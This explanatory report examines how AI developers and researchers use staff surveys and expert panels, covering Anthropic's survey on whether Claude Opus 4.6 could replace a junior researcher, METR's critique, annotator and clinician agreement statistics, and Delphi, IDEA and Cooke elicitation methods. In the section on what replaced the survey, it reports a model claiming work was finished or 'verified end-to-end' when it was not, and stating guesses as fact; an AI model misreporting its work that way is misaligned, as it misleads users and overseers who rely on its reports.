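In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after concluding that the model could not do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. METR reviewed the evidence and found it inadequate, though it agreed that the risk was very low. By June, Anthropic was defending the same kind of conclusion about a newer model without citing a staff survey.

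The survey was about a model's capability, not whether a safety tool worked. But much like experts who say a tool helped them, the employees had to estimate something they hadn't observed, in this case what Opus 4.6 could do after three more months of improvements to the software around it.

### Why Anthropic asked its staff

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic bases its precautions on what its models can do. In early 2026, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's ways of assessing and controlling risk could not keep up. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to keep it under a set level of security and explain in writing how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

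Anthropic had used automated tests to rule out that a model could replace a junior researcher, since a model can't do so if it fails a task that the researcher could do. This reasoning works only while models fail, and Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests. One test was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times as fast. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times as fast using experimental scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and organize its work.

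Once Opus 4.6 passed these tests, Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the possibility that it could replace a researcher. Passing didn't show that it could, since a researcher's job includes vaguely defined projects lasting weeks. Anthropic therefore turned to its employees' experience of using the model.

The release depended less on the answer than this suggests, because Anthropic already had the required security in place and had promised to write the risk assessment whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It made that promise to avoid depending on such a subjective judgement. The survey mattered more in the February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low.

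### Sixteen employees and one crucial question

Anthropic asked seven researchers about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and also included a staff survey in its assessment of Opus 4.5. Those surveys concentrated on heavy users of Claude. For the Opus 4.6 survey, the company deliberately included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged that it had to balance these two problems.

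The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven employees said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic contacted those last five. Some had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, such as that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the final result as none out of 16.

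The employees also estimated how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. The estimated increases ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Differences in the employees' jobs could explain some of that range, but the trials in the previous section give reason to doubt the estimates.

The comments were more informative. Employees said the model had enough "raw power" for an entry-level job and sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some guidance. But they said it missed simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic could check for these specific weaknesses in records of the model's work.

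Anthropic acknowledged that it had set no rule in advance for how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It described its case as more tenuous than for any previous model, and it expected models in the near future to cross the threshold.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) rated its objections by how much each affected Anthropic's argument. It classed the sample of 16 as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one.

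The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic would still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 45% chance of crossing a danger threshold within three months is not a very low risk. Asking more employees the same question would not have fixed this problem.

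METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter well. It cited its own trial, in which developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. It was especially sceptical that employees who hadn't used a model for long could predict how good it might become with better scaffolding.

The survey's wording may have pushed answers in a reassuring direction, though METR rated this problem as minor. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is Anthropic's name for a higher level of risk and precautions. According to its first line, it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level. METR did not object to stating the purpose, but thought that doing so might make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. The crucial question also appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next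 3 months". That label seems the worse fault, because employees could see from it which answer the company expected.

Another minor issue was that Anthropic followed up only with the five employees who gave worrying answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations. But people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a direct conversation than on a form. Even if nobody felt any pressure, the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. If some of the 11 reassuring employees had also misread the question, for instance by imagining a harder threshold, Anthropic would not have found out.

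One of the five never said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who didn't believe the model met it. In its summary of the original review, METR considered this a significant issue because the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to report that 15 people thought the chance was below 50%, some of them after follow-up, and that one hadn't directly answered.

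The Risk Report also left out the word "modest," which the survey had used to describe the improvements to scaffolding. An employee could believe that large improvements would be enough but modest ones wouldn't, and the system card mentions that some respondents did think Opus 4.6 could do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools.

METR raised two further objections that would have applied even to a perfect survey. First, AI could be dangerous without completely replacing researchers. If it wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, AI development could still speed up enormously. Second, METR wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, though it thought the assumption was probably correct.

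### Why METR still agreed that the risk was low

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original Risk Report. It agreed because of other evidence. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model publicly for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

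Months of uneventful public use can support a judgement made in May, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6 in February. The conclusion held up, but that doesn't make the survey a sound basis for reaching it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report by disclosing the missing answer and restoring the word "modest". It published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that assumed these changes. The changes would make the report's description of the survey more accurate, but they would not address the 50% option or the employees' ability to answer.

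METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the terms of the review let Anthropic redact sensitive information or veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing and let a critical review appear. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never come out. METR could also have disclosed any redactions. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

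### The fourfold productivity figure

Anthropic surveyed its staff again, this time 18 people, about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it described in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that talking to the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had before, but it reported them without following up.

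Five of 16 employees initially gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 gave one about a stronger model. The samples are too small to show whether staff opinion had changed, and the two groups may have understood the question differently. But if the survey were a sensitive measure of capability, the share should have risen.

By then Anthropic had also replaced the threshold. The new one would be met if a model could substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition made productivity estimates more important.

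Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic said it took this figure seriously, but calculated that overall progress had less than doubled, because research also needs computing power for experiments. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what staff reported.

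Anthropic also had reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own. It investigated them and found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. It admitted that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias. Nobody looked for contributions that staff had overlooked, so the procedure was one-sided in the same way as the follow-up on Opus 4.6.

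Critics objected that the fourfold figure had no clear meaning. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it could mean AI helped as much as making every employee work four times as fast, or as much as hiring three more people for each existing one. The first would be worth much more, because extra people have to divide the work and coordinate. The figure could also mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even if some of those tasks weren't worth doing.

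Redwood's own rough guess was that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. It also doubted the fortyfold estimate, and offered a simple formula for how faster staff affect progress. If staff work L times as fast and computing power stays the same, the pace of AI progress is multiplied by:

(2/3) × L^a + 1/3

The final third represents progress that comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster staff don't affect. The exponent a describes how much research depends on people's work as opposed to computing power for experiments. Redwood's best guess for a was 0.55, but it considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice makes a large difference:

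| Value of a | Pace of progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Staff speed needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

If staff really worked four times as fast, Anthropic could be well short of a doubling or already past it. The formula gives a requirement of about fortyfold only if a is about 0.25. Even a perfectly accurate survey of productivity would not settle whether Anthropic has reached a doubling, because employees have no special knowledge of the exponent.

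In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a March poll of 130 research employees, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, and was meant to exclude work they did only because AI made it easy. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. It noted that many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or sources of bias, and cited METR's evidence that developers overestimate AI's benefits.

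The 130 answers gave a much better picture of what staff believed than 16 or 18 could, but did little to settle whether staff were right. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed, and Anthropic itself said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

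### What took the survey's place

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, cites no staff survey in its section on AI research. The most important evidence is still the company's own experience. Anthropic says it has used the model extensively and the model doesn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. For Mythos Preview, the company had explained that its Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement by talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic therefore still relied heavily on the judgement of staff, but no longer expressed it as a number out of 16.

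The company supported this judgement with records of the model's behaviour. It examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version and, with Claude's help, grouped the mistakes. In 41 cases the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one of those 16, it told a user that a revenue report had been "verified end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it.

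A reader can judge such an example without trusting anyone's impression of the model, an advantage over the survey. But Anthropic published no matching count of how often its junior researchers make similar mistakes. Without that baseline, the records show the model's flaws more clearly than how far it is from replacing a person.

Anthropic also tracked its models' combined scores on many benchmarks over time. Mythos 5 was above the long-term trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had been, so the company saw no sign that progress was speeding up further. Its internal measures of how much AI accelerated research, most of them unpublished, still included direct estimates of productivity. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR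 said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Anthropic had less reason to reopen the question after two releases that summer, because neither model was more capable overall than ones it had already assessed, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In a new Risk Report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not done so, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, introduced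 what the company called its latest and most capable model, so assessments of weaker models could not settle the question for this one.

Anthropic has also reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. This measure doesn't rely on employees' opinions of their own productivity, but Redwood Research warns that the share of work an AI does is hard to convert into a speed-up.

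Suppose coding used to take half of employees' time, and the code Claude wrote saved them 80% of that time. The same work would then take 60% as long, making them about 1.7 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if they spent much of the saved time checking Claude's code.

### What carries over to safety tools

Anthropic wanted to show that a model lacked an ability, so low answers were reassuring, whereas for a safety tool high answers are. The flaws in the survey could mislead a company in either case. Suppose the bank in the Lantern example asks its auditors whether the tool is "at least somewhat helpful", then contacts only those who say no. Some may explain that they misunderstood the question, which would raise the approval rate. But the bank won't find out whether any auditors who said yes also misunderstood it, or whether "somewhat helpful" meant finding one extra fault a year or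 one an hour.

METR's other evidence, the absence of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research, would be harder to replace. Somebody would probably have noticed such a change within months, so the lack of reports was some evidence that it hadn't happened. When an auditing tool misses a fault, there may be no visible sign, so someone at the bank would have to search for missed faults by another method.

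### METR's repairs and what they leave unsolved

METR recommended that future surveys add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage. It also asked for neutral wording, more respondents, and details of how long respondents had used the model and with what access. These changes are easy to make, and the first would have removed the most damaging flaw in the Opus 4.6 survey. METR also suggested tracking other signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently the company trains models and how much it spends on research.

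Surveying more people would measure opinion inside the company more precisely. If none of 160 people said yes, instead of none of 16, the upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes would fall from 17% to about 2%. But all 160 could still have the same mistaken impression of the model.

Redwood would put less weight on surveying a representative sample and more on hearing from employees who understand exactly what the question means and have thought hard about it. That might reduce confusion over terms such as "productivity", though people who spend a lot of time forecasting AI could share assumptions that their colleagues don't.

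An employee who writes 1% in a percentage box gives a more useful answer than one who ticks "below 50%", but the company still needs to know whether events the employee calls 1% likely happen about 1% of the time. One question about one model cannot show that, whatever happens over the next three months.

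## What does it mean when experts disagree?

Experts often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is safe. One of them may have misapplied the rule, the rule may be unclear, or they may want different things from a chatbot. Each cause needs a different remedy, and an agreement score doesn't show which cause is responsible. Disagreement doesn't always weaken the case for a tool. Two judges may give a policy very different marks and still agree that it is better than the alternative. But if judges disagree about the difference a tool makes, the claim that it works is in doubt.

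### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two of the bank's auditors read the same 100 chatbot replies and mark each one harmful or harmless. They agree on 90, but two people who assigned the labels at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of replies on which the auditors agree. Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance if each auditor assigned the two labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

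| | Harmful replies are common | Harmful replies are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both auditors say harmful | 40 | 1 |
| Only the first says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 50 | 89 |
| Raw agreement (Po) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement (Pe) | 50.5% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

When harmful replies are common, each auditor marks 45% of replies harmful. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, both would say harmful 0.45 × 0.45 of the time and harmless 0.55 × 0.55 of the time, so they would agree on 50.5% of replies. When harmful replies are rare, each auditor marks only 6% harmful, so they would agree by chance on nearly 89%.

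The low kappa reflects real disagreement. Between them, the two auditors marked 11 replies harmful, but they agreed on only one of those. Kappa is also unstable when a label is rare. If both auditors had changed the same reply from harmless to harmful, kappa would have doubled to 0.23. Researchers should therefore report kappa along with raw agreement and how often each judge used each label.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports only raw agreement. Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply about suicide, psychosis or emotional reliance was desirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician called half the replies undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if each called a fifth undesirable.

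### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement among annotators, the people or AI models that label data. Suppose the bank's rule is "Mark a reply harmful if it gives risky financial advice."

- **Mistakes.** A customer asks how to gamble their savings and the chatbot refuses to help. One auditor marks the reply harmful because the question was alarming. The remedy is better training and checking.
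- **Ambiguity.** The chatbot says that shares have historically earned more than savings accounts. One auditor considers this advice and another considers it information. The bank should rewrite the rule.
- **Values.** The chatbot explains payday loans to a customer who can't pay the rent. One auditor thinks the bank should never help anyone take on such a loan. Another thinks the customer will borrow anyway and is better off informed. More training won't settle this, so someone has to decide which view the bank will follow, or how to accommodate both.

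The last two sources of disagreement can be hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of the principle that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any precise version of it would favour one idea of equality over others. A majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreements between annotators, treats all three sources alike.

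### Working out an annotator's rules from their labels

Researchers could ask annotators to explain their labels, but that takes time, and people often can't report accurately on how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead build an Annotator Policy Model, a simple model of the rules an annotator seems to follow:

1. GPT-4o lists the words and phrases relevant to safety in a large set of conversations. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
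2. Another model marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. It records that a text mentions a weapon, for example, but not whether the mention is harmful.
3. For each annotator, a statistical model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, predict the label "unsafe". It assumes that a text is safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm.
4. The researchers compare the rules for different annotators and look for those that only one of them seems to use.

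The validation relied mostly on five AI annotators, which disagreed with one another on 10% to 20% of texts. The policy models predicted these annotators' labels correctly 71% to 83% of the time. The paper's abstract puts accuracy above 80%, but only five of the 20 results for AI annotators exceed that. The versions built from if-then rules caught just 47% to 78% of the texts the annotators called unsafe.

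Two other tests examined whether the learned rules were the right ones. The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove whatever the policy model had flagged. In most cases the annotator's new label matched the policy model's prediction, though some edits only added a note saying the text was fictional.

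Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each labelled. Some people had marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot answered safely. The researchers class this as a mistake, since the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous instructions. They also attribute some differences between groups to values. In one conversation, the chatbot kindly steered someone who believed in a flat Earth towards talking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older people were more likely to accept it.

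These classifications are partly guesswork because, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why. An annotator who objects to a change of subject may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a chatbot has a duty to correct falsehoods. Researchers could find out by clarifying the instructions and asking people to label the conversations again, but Oesterling and colleagues leave that to future work.

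A dozen experts in an hour-long session produce too few labels for this method. A small study could instead show each expert some cases twice, then clarify the rule and ask again. Experts who contradict themselves on the same case are probably making mistakes. A disagreement that disappears once the rule is clear probably came from ambiguity, while one that remains is more likely to reflect different values. Repeating cases matters even with highly trained experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. When the cells were abnormal but not clearly cancerous, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

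### Agreement in the policy-tool studies

In the PolicyPad study, the two annotators who made the final decision on which statements were novel had an initial kappa of 0.41. Feng and colleagues say they mostly disagreed because they interpreted "novelty" differently, which makes this a case of ambiguity. The kappa may also understate how often they agreed, because GPT-4.1 had already screened the statements and most of those left may have been novel. When one label dominates, chance agreement is high, and kappa corrects for it. A kappa of 0.41 means about 70% raw agreement if each annotator called half the statements novel, but 81% if each called four-fifths of them novel.

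Each annotator's count of novel statements for each tool, from before they discussed their disagreements, would be more useful. If both had found several times as many with PolicyPad, their disagreement about what counts as novel would hardly matter. If only one had, the result would depend on that annotator's definition.

Agreement was higher in the Policy Projector study than in the PolicyPad study. Two researchers labelled the 300 messages used to test Policy Projector's classifier, and their kappa was 0.79. The classifier's kappa was 0.67 with one researcher and 0.73 with the other, so it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. But the participants who wrote the concepts didn't label the messages, so the study can't show whether the classifier applied the concepts as they intended. The higher agreement also doesn't show that the Policy Projector team was more careful,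 because it is easier to decide whether a message mentions cruelty to animals than whether a rule adds anything to three existing rulebooks.

The concepts varied far more. Of the participants' 31 concepts, 28 were distinct, and even the overlapping ones had different definitions. One participant defined bullying as abuse meant to make someone feel bad, and another as anything that affects the user's mental health.

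Lam and colleagues take this variety as evidence that having several people write policy is valuable. It could also mean that a company's policy depends on who happened to use the tool. We can't tell from the count which reading is right, because Lam and colleagues told participants to write from their own perspective and gave them little time. If 12 people who agreed about everything each drew two or three concepts at random from a shared list of 150, we would expect only about three overlaps.

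A better test would be to run each participant's policies on the same 400 messages. If the policies blocked different messages, participants could say whether they disagreed about those messages or had not thought of such cases. Variety is useful when a team pools its drafts, since each person fills gaps that others left, but it is a problem when one person's draft goes straight into a product.

### When clinicians rate chatbots

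In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and anything below 0.40 is poor under a common guideline. The psychiatrists differed most over replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least over replies about ADHD.

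The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews, Rater C wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be a therapist.

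Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which discussion would not reconcile. That may be partly true, but some of the disagreement looks easier to resolve. The scoring guide reserves a 4 for replies with a "clear role statement", and Rater C said that few replies had one. If so, many of Rater A's 4s don't fit the guide. The researchers could have asked whether the chatbot said it was an AI and whether it recommended professional help. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed on these facts, leaving only the dispute about whether a chatbot *must* say it is an AI.

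The paper also treats Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that Rater C saw more danger. In the published guide, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so those scores would make Rater C the least worried of the three. If Rater C used the scale backwards, the scores reflect a mistake rather than a different view of harm.

Clinicians agreed much more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026). Six clinicians took turns rating 90 simulated conversations with various levels of suicide risk, and three of them rated each conversation independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but allows more than two judges. All three gave the same rating 74.7% of the time.

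These clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about safety when it needed to. They also trained together and got feedback after every 30 conversations. This suggests that detailed criteria help, although the two studies used different conversations and statistics, so their figures aren't directly comparable. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and may have shared its view of good care.

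Even with the form, the most common disagreement was an extreme one, between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". It accounted for 27.5% of the 229 conflicting pairs of ratings. Averaging the two ratings would produce a verdict of "mediocre", which neither clinician gave.

### Should researchers average disagreement away?

If disagreement is noise, the remedy is to recruit more judges and average their ratings. When a single judge's ratings have reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability:

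k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The psychiatrists' overall ICC was 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of all three. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists for the ratings as a whole and 42 for boundaries. But even a reliable average would only measure the profession's average opinion. If half of psychiatrists wanted an explicit statement and half didn't, the typical reply might consistently average 3, and a developer still wouldn't know whether to include the statement.

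Jafari and colleagues prefer to treat disagreement as a finding. They recommend reporting how much experts agree on each factor, asking experts to state their approach before they start, and sending the most contested kinds of case for human review. This preserves information that averaging loses, but it can also make careless judgments look like meaningful disagreement.

Most disagreement may not come from lasting differences between experts. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether chatbot replies to health questions met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate.

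Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%. Researchers could therefore reduce some disagreement by writing fuller test cases, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained.

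The choice between the two positions can change the verdict on a tool. Suppose Lantern is good at finding replies that lack a disclaimer, and only one of the bank's two auditors counts these as faults. That auditor finds six faults an hour with Lantern and four without, while the other finds three either way. On average, the auditors find one more fault an hour with Lantern, but neither auditor's own result matches that average. It would be more accurate to say that Lantern helps find missing disclaimers, which is useful only to a bank that requires them.

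The same question applies to OpenAI's claim that its clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. If clinicians mislabelled 15% of replies at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time, which is within the range of agreement OpenAI reported. These errors would also make the improvement look smaller. A true fall in undesirable replies from 40% to 20% would appear as a fall from 43% to 29%, which is a drop of about a third instead of a half.

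But if the clinicians had different standards, the improvement could be large by one standard and negligible by another. For example, a model that refers more users to hotlines would seem a bigger improvement to clinicians who put safety first than to those who want to keep the user talking. OpenAI could check this by calculating the improvement separately for each clinician who rated enough replies from both models.

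### Agreement reached by talking

Groups can also appear to agree more than their members do. PolicyPad participants rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness, and a group's shared policy didn't record whether everyone supported a rule or one person suggested it and no one objected. Half the groups included people who already knew each other professionally. Feng and colleagues saw no effect of this on the quality of discussion, but private doubts are hard to observe.

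Discussion can still help, because an expert may point out a fact that others missed, and the group should then change its mind. To tell whether people were persuaded or were just being polite, researchers can record each person's judgement privately before and after the discussion. The novelty annotators did the first of these steps by labelling the statements independently, which is why we know their initial kappa. Formal elicitation protocols include such steps.

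### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can change a result as much as the choice of tool. The three psychiatrists, Raters A, B and C, gave average scores of 3.8, 3.5 and 2.1 on boundaries. With only Raters A and B, the overall average would have been 3.7, and with only Raters B and C, it would have been 2.8. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches, which probably increased disagreement. Bentley and colleagues recruited from a single employer, which probably reduced it.

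Raters can reach high agreement without being experts. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for judging replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The people who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement, but the researchers left the use of specialists as raters to future work. The result suggests that the criteria are easy to apply, but it doesn't show that a psychiatrist would accept the verdicts.

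Clinical training is also only one kind of relevant knowledge. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer-support workers may judge a chatbot differently. A psychiatrist may know which replies are clinically risky, while a former patient may know which would make them close the chat. Including these other groups would probably lower agreement, but the ratings would better represent the people the chatbot affects.

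Including more people doesn't settle how to combine their views. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so the combined policy covers replies that any group considers harmful. This protects minorities when the majority overlooks a harm. But their method learns only reasons to call a reply unsafe, so adding a group can make the policy stricter but never more lenient. A group that suffers when a chatbot refuses to talk about suicide would have no way to register its objection.

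## Do formal elicitation methods make a small panel more reliable?

Formal elicitation means collecting experts' judgements with a fixed protocol. A good protocol can make a small panel more reliable, mainly by revealing when experts have misread a question and by keeping confident members from dominating quiet ones. It can't supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. One protocol also gives more weight to experts who do well on a test of questions with known answers, but AI safety has few such questions, so the test is hard to set.

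### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same question and background material.
2. Each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it.
3. The facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary, including the reasons behind unusual answers.
4. The experts revise their estimates privately. The cycle repeats until the estimates settle, or for a fixed number of rounds.

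Anonymity in a Delphi study lets panelists change their minds without embarrassment and disagree with a famous colleague without knowing whose view it is. But three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts investigate the question, and each privately writes down a first estimate. They then see one another's estimates and discuss them, partly to check that everyone understood the question the same way. Afterwards each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the researchers combine these mathematically, so the experts don't need to reach a consensus. In the full version, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Thinking about the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

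Roger Cooke, a mathematician, published the classical model in 1991. It tests the experts with "seed questions" from their own field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. The researchers measure how far the expert departs from this pattern:

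T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a T at least this large by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The researchers multiply this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

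### A worked example

Suppose three of the bank's auditors estimate the chance that Lantern will miss a serious fault next year. They first answer ten seed questions, such as how many customers complained about the chatbot in March. For simplicity, their ranges are equally informative, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Auditor | True answers in each of the four intervals | Calibration score | Weight | Estimated chance of a missed fault |
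|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 84% | 40% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 16% | 20% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 0% | 5% |

The panel's estimate is 22% with equal weights and 37% with performance weights. Auditor C was confident that Lantern would catch everything, but was also far too confident on the seed questions. Six of the ten true answers fell outside C's ranges, which should have contained about nine.

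The weights depend heavily on a few answers. If two of Auditor B's four misses had landed just inside the range, one at each end, B's calibration score would have been 0.83 instead of 0.10. B would then have had more weight than A, and the panel's estimate would have been 28%. Also, someone who knows how many customers complained in March may not be able to predict what Lantern will miss.

### Do the protocols improve accuracy?

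In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of people's separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. That is a fairly good record, but many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions.

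Delphi's critics point out that estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. Someone who sees that everyone else said 20% may move from 50% to 30% because of a good argument, or just to avoid standing out. IDEA therefore doesn't aim for consensus. Its developers have found that discussion followed by a private second estimate improves accuracy, though the second estimates are no longer independent.

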